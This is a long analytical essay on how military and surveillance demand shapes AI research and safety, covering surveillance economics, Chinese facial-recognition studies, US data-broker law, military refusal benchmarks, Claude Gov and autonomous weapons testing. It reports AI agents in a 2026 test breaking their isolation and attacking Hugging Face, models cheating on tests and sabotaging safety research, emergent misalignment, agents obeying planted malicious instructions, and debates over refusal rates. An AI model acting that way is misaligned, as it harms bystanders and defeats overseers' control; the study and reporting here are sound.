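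Some American politicians want to go further. In September 2025 a House committee identified about 1,400 papers from the previous two years by Pentagon-funded researchers and Chinese partners, and said that more than half involved organisations tied to China's defence research. The committee was looking for national security risks, so it had little reason to assess what American science gained from the same papers.

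The evidence on public funding is mixed. The administration's budget for fiscal year 2026 would have cut the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of American computer science, by 57%, while sparing AI more than other subjects. Congress rejected most of the cut. In 2025 the Pentagon also ended its Minerva Research Initiative, which funded social science, including work on the political effects of new technologies. This made defence research narrower.

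Simmons-Edler and colleagues were most accurate about the merging of civilian and military work. Companies have faced both incentives and pressure to take defence contracts, as the dispute over Claude shows. In 2024 Bavaria banned its universities from adopting "civil clauses", which are promises to do only non-military research. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed opening its next main research programme, which begins in 2028, to dual-use projects, whereas the current one has an exclusively civilian focus. Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains much of this change in Europe, and European governments have a strong case that they need better defences, though autonomous weapons are only one part of what they plan.

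Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposed that universities handle military money as many handle industry money, with ethics training, administrative oversight and clear rules on which projects are acceptable, rather than refuse all of it. The rules would make the most direct weapons work visible to colleagues, but they would not reveal when a researcher changes topic before applying for funding.

### From "safety" to "security"

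Governments have also set up bodies to test AI. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks and commit crimes, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also said the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

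The institute kept most of its technical agenda, including research on whether people might lose control of AI. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered both misuse and loss of control. The institute's testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, but safeguards had improved in some areas. An expert needed about ten minutes to get around one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

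The American change went further. In March 2025, Wired reported that the US institute had removed references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with outside researchers and added a priority on reducing "ideological bias". In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and gained a larger role in assessing foreign AI.

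Its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published that September, shows how this role can serve both safety and rivalry. The testers found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models they tested to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Users of any nationality would want to know about this safety problem. But a centre that must also promote American AI has less reason to publicise a similar weakness in an American model.

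The British government wanted to attract AI investment as well as protect national security, and the American administration objected to regulation and to what it considered political bias, so military demand was not the main cause of either change. Both governments could keep technical safety research because being able to control a model also helps security. Work on fairness was easier to drop, but an error rate that differs between groups is also a reliability problem, and it is dangerous when police or soldiers use software to decide whom to stop or attack.

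## How demand for surveillance shapes AI research

Police forces and intelligence agencies want AI that can follow one person among millions or work out which people deserve attention. This differs from military targeting, where a program has to find an object such as a tank in a valley.

### What AI adds to surveillance

Governments have held large amounts of personal data for decades, but somebody had to read it. Suppose an analyst needs one working day to combine a person's phone locations, purchases, camera sightings and messages into a profile. Profiling 10 million people would occupy 40,000 analysts for a year, so an agency would have to choose whom to profile. Software that builds each profile in seconds largely removes that limit. KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who warned that AI can turn purchased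 records into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale".

Combining records reveals more than any single record does. Data brokers, which collect and resell personal information, usually sell location records without the phone owner's name. But Bill Budington of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a privacy group, told KIOS that existing tools show where a phone is at night and during working hours. Few people share both a home and a workplace, so an address list may be enough to identify the owner by name.

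Targeted surveillance gathers data about a person already under suspicion, while mass surveillance gathers data about everyone and looks for suspects afterwards. AI makes mass surveillance in particular much cheaper. Either kind can be open, as when a city puts up signs about its cameras, or covert, when people do not know that an agency is watching them or which software it uses. A person misidentified by an openly used camera can at least complain, but a person on a secret list may never learn why the police keep stopping them.

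### Police contracts and facial recognition in China

The strongest evidence that state buyers steer AI development comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in Chinese prefectures between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and of the software that 7,837 facial-recognition firms had registered with the state. Police and other public security agencies had awarded these firms about 28,000 of the contracts.

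The researchers first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition. They compared each prefecture with itself over time and found that about 18 more incidents of unrest (one standard deviation) increased purchases in the next quarter by 0.7 contracts (about 0.2 standard deviations). Prefectures averaged 1.7 contracts a quarter.

Something else, such as a local boom, might cause both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to predict unrest. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a town has a protest too, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. Unrest predicted this way had a larger effect on purchases, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

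The software also seems to have helped the police limit unrest. Where agencies had already bought one standard deviation more of it, weather that favours protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. The reduction was about half where they had also bought cameras. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference.

Beraja and colleagues then looked at firms that won politically motivated contracts, which they defined as those a public security agency awarded after a quarter of above-median unrest. In the two years after its first such contract, a firm released about 10 more software products than expected, a rise of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers and three or four for governments. The winning firms had not been growing unusually fast before the contract.

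How much of this is due to surveillance depends on the comparison. Police contractors released almost 10 more products than firms whose first contract came from another kind of agency in a place with similar levels of unrest. When the researchers also accounted for the firm's size and the contract's value, the gap fell to about four products and was no longer statistically significant, although a similar gap remained significant in the weather-based version of the analysis. They consider this adjustment too strict, because money is one of the ways a contract helps a firm. That is reasonable, but it remains unclear how much of the effect comes from the police being a large customer.

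Police forces also supply data. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, divided public security contracts by how many high-resolution cameras local government units had already bought. Over three years, firms with contracts in prefectures with many cameras released about two more commercial products than firms with contracts in prefectures with few. Both groups worked for the police, so the difference probably came from the video, which shows faces from many angles, in quantities few private firms could collect. A firm can train an algorithm on that video and then sell a version to shops.

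The researchers could not observe officials' motives, and most of the new products and upgrades they counted were small. They do not claim that China's AI industry depends mainly on repression. They studied only facial recognition, which is a more serious gap for anyone asking what AI researchers would otherwise have done. They found no sign that the contractors' growth held back other facial-recognition firms, but they could not tell whether it drew engineers away from other branches of AI.

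### From research papers to surveillance patents

A second group of researchers covered a much wider field but had less evidence about causes. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) traced three decades of papers on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, to the patents that cited them. Nature published the work in 2025. The study covered more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*.

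Researchers found that computer-vision research had fed into more than 11,000 surveillance patents. The number of papers that led to such patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In most institutions, countries and subfields whose papers led to patents, more than half of those papers led to surveillance patents. The United States and China produced far more of the papers behind surveillance patents than any other country.

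Kalluri and colleagues also read a random subset of 100 papers and patents by hand. Nature Asia reports that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents in that subset extracted data about humans. They read by hand partly because researchers often write about detecting "objects" when the objects are people, as two of the team explained in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. A keyword search for "surveillance" would miss such papers.

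The main objection is that the coding is too broad. Extracting data about humans includes not only recognising faces but also detecting people at the shops and analysing spaces such as homes, roads and offices. A driverless car, for example, has to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) says only that most of the patents "can be used" in surveillance technologies, not that anyone uses them that way. Companies also patent many things they never build, and the fivefold increase in the count partly reflects the growth of the whole field.

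Georgetown University's CSET took a narrower approach, searching papers from 2015 to 2019 for "visual surveillance research", meaning algorithms such as facial recognition that can be used to watch individuals or groups. CSET warned that only a small segment of computer vision may bear on any particular use, and that people often use the same algorithms for harmless purposes such as tagging friends in photos. CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature* points out that counting papers can also miss surveillance work, because publications leave out classified research and unpublished industry work, the most likely sources of covert tools.

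The patent study shows that much of computer vision can easily be turned to surveillance, but not that governments caused this, because patents list the inventor and owner but not the customer who wanted the technology. The Chinese studies come much closer to establishing a cause, but they cover only one industry in one country.

### Why "lawful" does not mean limited

The US government can buy much of the data it needs for mass surveillance. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in Carpenter v. United States that police generally need a warrant to demand a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. Congress also changed the law in 2015 to stop federal agencies collecting Americans' data in bulk. But phone apps gather the same kind of information, and brokers sell it to advertisers. Agencies can buy it too,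 without a warrant. The FBI, the Pentagon and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have all had contracts for tools that use location data from brokers, according to KIOS.

The "all lawful uses" clause matters in large part because of this gap. Common Dreams' *Rights and Tech Coalition Calls On Congress to End Warrantless Mass Surveillance* quotes a New York Times report that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "the collection and analysis of unclassified, commercial bulk data on Americans", such as location and web-browsing records. The Pentagon's spokesman had called mass surveillance of Americans illegal, but a department that buys everyone's location records and has a model search them may not be breaking any law. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance would have restricted such work even where it was legal.

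The government says these purchases are legal and useful. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told senators under oath in March 2026 that the bureau buys commercial data in ways "consistent with the Constitution" and that this has produced valuable intelligence. He declined to promise that it would not buy Americans' location data. A spokesperson later told FedScoop that Patel had not said the bureau was buying such data (*Privacy advocates sound alarm on 'data broker loophole' used by FBI*). Patel's predecessor had indicated in 2023 that the FBI had moved away from location data from online advertising.

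Senator Tom Cotton defended the practice at the same hearing, arguing that if anyone else can buy a record, the FBI should be able to buy it to find a child molester or a cartel leader. This argument is persuasive when agents already have a suspect. It is weaker for bulk purchases, because advertisers cannot arrest people and usually want to sell them things rather than learn which meetings they attend. AI weakens it further, because combining ten datasets into one profile may reveal something that no broker had offered for sale.

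Existing safeguards are limited. The intelligence agencies published a framework for overseeing commercial data in May 2024, but in March 2026 FedScoop could not establish whether it was still in force. Law enforcement agencies had published no similar framework, and the FBI did not answer questions about whether it audits its purchases of such data.

Reformers' best chance to change the rules in 2026 was the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners. More than 130 organisations asked Congress to use the renewal to require court approval before agencies buy data they would otherwise need a court order to get.

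Congress did neither. The House voted 235–191 on 29 April to extend Section 702 to 2029 with more checks on FBI searches, including approval by the bureau's lawyers and criminal penalties for knowing violations. On 5 June the Senate voted 52–47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The authority lapsed a week later, but collection continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the surveillance court approves collection a year at a time and had done so in March. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the court's orders last until 17 March 2027.

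By late November Congress was still arguing over whether to attach a renewal of Section 702 to a larger bill. Civil liberties groups were again asking for a ban on buying Americans' data, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* A House bill to require probable cause for access to private digital data had been in committee since April. The lapse of Section 702 did not affect data purchases, because agencies never needed that authority to buy data.

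### What this does to safety

Demand for surveillance could make AI less safe in three steps. First, it draws engineers and data towards identifying people and analysing them in bulk. Secrecy then keeps outsiders from finding errors in the resulting tools. Finally, agencies turn tools built for foreign targets on their own citizens. The evidence is uneven, and each step includes something nobody has measured.

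The Chinese studies show that police contracts and police video increase the output of facial-recognition firms. They do not show that this reduces work on safety or on anything else. That inference is plausible because experienced engineers are scarce, but a firm may also hire people who would otherwise have worked on phone cameras rather than on safety.

Secrecy matters because even a small error rate produces many mistakes when a surveillance system covers millions of people. In 2018 a municipal police department in China's Heilongjiang province ordered a facial-recognition system that would cover at least 30 million people. If such a system wrongly linked one person in 10,000 to a suspect (an invented rate), it would produce 3,000 false suspects. Outside researchers could measure the true rate only with access to the system and the results of its matches.

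The US National Institute of Standards and Technology independently tests and ranks facial-recognition algorithms that companies submit. When Beraja and colleagues wrote, Chinese firms held the top four places. A police force that wants to find the right person has good reason to buy an accurate algorithm. But a laboratory ranking does not show how well the software works with a dirty street camera, or how officers respond to a doubtful match. An officer prone to automation bias may treat a doubtful match as proof.

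Public knowledge of a surveillance tool does not guarantee that anyone checks how well it works. *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law* found that researchers had hardly studied the effectiveness or reliability of common police tools in American cities, including facial recognition, licence-plate readers and gunshot detectors, even though residents know about many of them. Covert use probably makes the problem worse because it also prevents complaints and court challenges, but no one has published a comparison of error rates in secret and open systems.

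Secrecy can make official surveillance figures look better than they should, as a dispute over Section 702 shows. Patel told Congress that more than 99% of the FBI's searches complied with the rules. But *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reports that the surveillance court had objected to filters that let analysts pull Americans' messages out of intercepted data without the required approvals or records. An opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire, *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that these searches therefore escaped both the audits and the annual count. If so, the 99% figure covers only the searches that agencies had logged.

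Secrecy had removed the public checks but not the court's review, which found the problem. The court still approved another year of collection, and the government's own deadline for reviewing the ruling for release passed on 13 September without publication. The case shows that a software change can remove a whole category of activity from the statistics that overseers rely on. It provides no evidence about how often an AI model misidentifies people, because the filters were search tools and the objection concerned broken rules.

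The government's use of Section 702 data on Americans is the best-documented part of the argument. The law is meant for foreign targets, yet the FBI made up to 3.4 million searches for Americans' information in 2021. The government said more than half of these concerned foreign hackers' attempts to break into American infrastructure, and that the Americans were possible victims. Other searches are harder to defend. *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant* (Ruiz, 2026) cites 278,000 misuses reported to the surveillance court, involving people such as Black Lives Matter protesters, journalists and donors to a congressional campaign.

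ICE has similarly used immigration enforcement tools on protesters and people who record its agents, including facial recognition, licence-plate data and demands for user information from technology companies, KIOS reports. That agencies will also use frontier models for domestic surveillance is still an inference, but a small one, because a model that summarises intercepted messages in Farsi can also summarise messages in English. On a classified network, the model's developer may have no way to notice the change in use.

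Much of this last harm would be intentional, so it falls outside the usual meaning of AI safety. It is still relevant to safety because demand for surveillance affects the limits that developers build into their models. A company that wants to sell to an intelligence agency has less reason to train its model to refuse to profile people, and a model that doesn't refuse will profile them for anyone who has access to it.

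### Would the technology have appeared anyway?

Many surveillance techniques also protect people, so a researcher who refused to work on any of them would give up those benefits too. Railway operators use video analysis to spot trespassers and people at risk of suicide, as well as possible terrorists, according to *Recent Advances in Video Analytics for Rail Network Surveillance*. One program that Beraja and colleagues classed as surveillance software helps parents find lost children. Banks detect fraud by looking for purchases that do not fit a customer's habits, much as intelligence agencies look for unusual behaviour.

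Commercial demand alone might have produced the techniques. Shops, phone makers and social networks all wanted facial recognition, and advertisers paid for the trade in location data before the police discovered it. The Chinese contracts and the patents do not rule this out for the field as a whole. But commercial demand does not easily explain why the Chinese firms' output rose just after a police contract, or why it rose more when the police had more cameras. State demand probably made the technology spread faster and cover more people, without being necessary to its invention.

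Private companies also respond to pressures that don't reach a secret police database. Facebook built one of the world's largest facial-recognition systems to tag users in photos. After lawsuits and years of public criticism, it announced in 2021 that it would shut down the system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

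## What military use requires of an AI model, and what that does to its safety training

Developers train their models to refuse requests that could help someone hurt people, but routine military work involves many such requests. An intelligence analyst may need a model to work out how a militia would attack a base, and a bomb-disposal engineer may need to know how a booby trap is wired. A militia member could send the same requests, and the model often has no way to identify the sender.

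Claude's refusals became evidence in the D.C. Circuit case over Anthropic's exclusion from defence work. PJ Media, a conservative commentary site, reports that, according to the record, Claude refused government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. The site attributes the majority opinion to the judge who dissented, so its other details may also be unreliable. A civilian case is better documented. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had worked promptly with the government to fix this, and that nothing in the record suggested malice or negligence.

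### How often models refuse military questions

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 31 public models refuse military questions. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 realistic questions without help from AI. The share of flat refusals ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1% and OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused 95.2%, although the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic and signed with OpenAI hours later. Both figures are for the commercial models, not the versions that governments use.

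These rates are much higher than a soldier would see in normal use, because the veterans deliberately wrote questions that a model might consider unsafe. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if commercial ones look unusable. Refusal rates also depend on how the questions are worded. When other AI models wrote variations on the veterans' questions, Opus refused 29.3% of them and GPT 5.2 refused 80.5%.

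*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found almost no refusals when it tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. The highest refusal rate was about 1.7%, and several models refused nothing. The researchers removed violent wording and asked which rule applied, whereas many of the veterans' questions asked for help with something dangerous. Even so, some smaller models refused questions about when troops may fire, apparently because their training against violence made them react to words such as "engage" and "hostile intent".

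Wrong answers were much more common than refusals in this test. The best models averaged 95.4% correct and the weakest 81.1%. Scores were lower on subjects such as the treatment of prisoners. Many of the models were small or old, so newer ones may do better. But an officer who gets a confident wrong answer about whom he is allowed to shoot may act on it, whereas he would notice a refusal immediately.

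### What changes in a government version

Lin's order describes three layers of protection in commercial Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security work, the safeguards only record a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything. The usage policy is also looser. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development among the permitted uses, which conflicts with Emil Michael's later complaint that Anthropic's terms ruled it out.

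When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models refuse less often when they work with classified material and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. It did not publish refusal rates.

Retraining a model to change how it handles one kind of request may also affect how it handles others, because retraining alters the weights that produce all of its behaviour. Removing a filter or rewriting a contract leaves those weights unchanged.

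### Whether loosening one behaviour loosens others

The best-known evidence that such effects can spread comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving users dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers had selected these eight questions, and the rate was lower on a wider set.

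Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models to find the cause of the change. A model trained on secure code stayed normal, as did one trained on the same flawed code when the user had openly asked for it for a computer security class. A third model, trained to comply with harmful requests, complied much more often than the original flawed-code model but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open-ended questions. Neither the flawed code alone nor the loss of refusals was therefore enough to cause the change. It seems to have happened because the assistant in the examples was secretly harming the person it was supposed to help.

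Later experiments mostly support that reading. In the version that Nature published in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases with a newer model, GPT-4.1. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject, but that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution, so ordinary training tends to produce it. Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests also tried to sabotage safety research. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

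No published experiment has tested for emergent misalignment after training on lawful military tasks. FitzGerald and colleagues came closest. Their company had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on military material, which hardly changed its refusal rate (97.0% before, 96.7% after). They then removed most of the refusals in a separate step, which raised the share of questions answered by 66.5 percentage points and reduced performance on other military tasks by 2% on average. They measured the model's skill but did not check whether it had become more willing to deceive its users or recommend harm on unrelated subjects.

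Training on lawful military data will probably do less damage than training on flawed code. An honest assessment of an enemy position helps the person who asked for it, and nobody hides its purpose. In that respect, it is more like flawed code requested for a security class than code meant to sabotage the user secretly. The result for the compliant model also suggests that an armed force can reduce refusals without making a model malicious.

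The comparison is not exact, though. Military work includes lawful deception of the enemy, and secrecy may lead trainers to remove the details that show an example is lawful, such as who asked and under which rules. A model trained on what remains might learn to help anyone plan an attack. Harmless data can also have wide effects. In another experiment, in late 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use bird names from a 19th-century book, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century.

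A defence ministry could test this cheaply by training one copy of a model on several thousand lawful tasks with their full context and a second copy on the same tasks without it. It could then ask both copies about medicine, politics and their own users. Until somebody runs this test, the more likely danger is a model that helps the wrong person with violence, rather than one that is hostile to everybody.

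### The dispute over obedience

FitzGerald and colleagues want closed military models to refuse nothing. They think a model must not turn down a legitimate question from a soldier, who may be in danger and short of time. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, also worried about overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

There is a safety argument for training military models not to refuse. Engineers treat the sudden loss of a function as a hazard, and if a model that sorts radar tracks for a warship declines to answer when the crew has 80 seconds to react, the crew can die. A hundred sailors will rarely refuse at the same moment, but every copy of a model has the same training, so a phrase in a standard message could accidentally make them all refuse at once.

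Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, however, so "shutting down" is a misleading description of the risk, at least for Claude. The remaining risk is that someone trained the model beforehand to refuse certain requests, by accident as easily as by design, and testers missed it. The government fell back on that possibility in court, according to an Anthropic filing quoted in Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. The Pentagon can reduce the risk by running thousands of realistic requests through each model, recording what it refuses, and keeping it out of jobs where a refusal would be fatal.

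A model that never refuses creates a different danger. American soldiers must obey lawful orders, but a court can punish them for carrying out a plainly illegal one. An unlawful operation has usually needed many people, such as analysts, clerks and technicians, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. If software does their work, a commander needs fewer willing people. This matters more for a campaign against political opponents, which takes months of watching and sorting, than for a single air strike.

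Current models would be bad at judging what is lawful, though. They may react to a word, as some did in the test by Johns and colleagues, and they rarely have the facts that decide whether an attack is legal. A model could instead display an objection, record it, and continue only when a named officer confirms the order. Confirming would take a few seconds and require the officer to take responsibility. This would work only if somebody outside the chain of command read the records, and the confirmation step would be too slow for missile defence.

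The D.C. Circuit's ruling pushes developers towards obedience because the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" new refusals in Claude, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a supply chain risk too. A developer that fears this label has a reason to remove refusals that might stop unlawful orders, along with those that obstruct lawful ones.

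### What the developer can see on a classified network

An AI company that watches customers use its models can learn which requests go wrong, notice misuse and block an account the same day. Anthropic can do almost none of this on the Pentagon's systems. According to Lin's order, it cannot read the prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov records.

The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version before approving it for use, comparing its behaviour with that of earlier models and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. It cannot patch a model the way a software company patches a program, so it has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon then tests and installs.

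This arrangement has one safety benefit, since the installed model stays the same as the one the testers examined. But any known fault also stays until the model is replaced. The Pentagon does not want to keep old models for long. Katsas wrote that it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and Hegseth's strategy calls for new models within 30 days of their public release. Each replacement may fix old faults and introduce new ones, so frequent replacement makes earlier tests less useful.

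When Claude Gov makes a mistake, the first person to notice is a user with a security clearance. Anthropic learns of it only if the Pentagon passes the report on, and other developers and the public may never find out. Asking can also be risky for a supplier. Bot Mutiny reports that Michael cited an Anthropic executive's question about one military operation as a reason to doubt that the company would keep Claude running. A company now has reason not to ask how its model performed, unless its contract gives it a formal way to find out.

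OpenAI may see more through the filters and staff with security clearances it said it would keep in place. Outsiders cannot tell whether those employees are allowed to share what they see with colleagues who train the next model.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

While the Pentagon was arguing in court that a model might do too little, OpenAI's agents did far more than anyone had asked in a July security test and attacked Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the test and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

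According to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, OpenAI later said that its models had also targeted three other companies, and Anthropic disclosed three break-ins of its own on 30 July. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, and AP reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

None of these agents worked for an armed force, but armed forces want agents with the same skills. The break-ins also show a weakness in the case for obedience. If METR is right about the motive, OpenAI's agents attacked a bystander while trying to succeed in the test they had been given, so training them to refuse less would not have made them easier to control.

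The Pentagon had already placed the responsibility on developers. In June, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reported Michael's concern that companies were releasing what amounted to "cyber weapons", such as Anthropic's Mythos model. He said they had to be "careful and thoughtful" about doing so. After the break-ins, the White House took the lead. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials were working out secret safety measures with the companies, which were offering their own ideas to keep getting federal contracts.

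In an order that June, President Trump had already called on major developers to submit new models for government review 30 days before release. He gave officials 60 days to write the framework, but the deadline passed on 1 August with no public announcement. A few days later, officials met the companies to settle the framework. Axios reported that it would cover only closed models, which their developers control tightly, and would exempt open ones, which anyone can download and modify. The exemption matters for defence because open models are the easiest to retrain for military use. EdgeRunner, for example, built its military models on open ones.

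A closed model could therefore get at most 60 days of government checks before the armed forces receive it: 30 before release under the review and up to 30 afterwards under Hegseth's deadline. Outsiders cannot tell how thorough the first 30 days are, because the framework is not public. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it. Semafor's *View* points out that the United States does not use secret methods to approve medicines or test car safety, but argues that the review's main use is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private. That justifies hiding the attacks that testers try, but not the criteria for passing.

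The testers' independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Testers who answer to the White House may hesitate to delay a model, because it wants agencies to adopt AI quickly, though closer contact could also give their warnings more weight.

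Some members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", Tucker reported. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed rules specifically for defence suppliers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in October. The bill would give the defence secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

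The bill would also require companies to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that it is material.

Those deadlines would not have led to earlier disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day. Some of Anthropic's incidents dated back to April, but the bill's deadlines would have run only from when the company discovered them. The requirements would be more useful for failures that no victim notices and that a company would rather not publicise.

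The $100 million threshold would probably leave out small firms that adapt open models for soldiers, and a company the Pentagon has excluded might not have to report to it. The duties Vincent describes also require companies to report to the Pentagon, but on a classified network the Pentagon sees the failure first, and the developer needs the Pentagon's report to fix the next model.

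## How autonomous weapons are tested, and what haste removes

An autonomous weapon may fire before anyone notices a fault, whereas a language model that fails on a classified network usually produces a bad answer, which an officer can still ignore. Armed forces therefore have to find a weapon's failures before they use it. The American procedure has five steps: setting requirements, developmental tests, operational tests, legal review and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials. Since 2025 the Pentagon has tried to speed up several of these steps.

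### From requirement to approval

A requirement states what a weapon must do and in what conditions. It helps testers only if it is specific enough for a test to show that a weapon has failed it, such as "recognise a tank at two kilometres in rain, 95 times out of 100" rather than "be reliable". Once the requirements are set, the maker and the office buying the weapon run developmental tests, in which engineers look for faults and fix them.

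In operational tests, ordinary soldiers or sailors use the weapon in realistic conditions, often against colleagues who play the enemy. Each service has a test agency that runs these tests and does not answer to the office buying the weapon. A Pentagon-wide office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approves the test plans of the largest programmes and reports on the results to Congress. By law, these programmes cannot enter full-rate production until DOT&E has reported.

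Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires both kinds of test for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of how the Pentagon buys it. The tests must give confidence that the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off the attack or request input from the operator. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed into the weapon.

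Lawyers then check whether the weapon complies with the law of war. They rely on the testers' results, because they cannot judge whether a drone distinguishes soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it mistakes one for the other.

Autonomous weapons outside four exempt categories also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The first review covers the weapon's design and the plans for testing it, and the second covers the test results, the operators' training and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it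 behaves in unintended ways. A weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment later change substantially.

Reviewers must also confirm that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that in 2016 American diplomats called this phrase deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the situation. A tester can measure whether an operator stops the weapon within two seconds, but not whether the operator's judgment is "appropriate".

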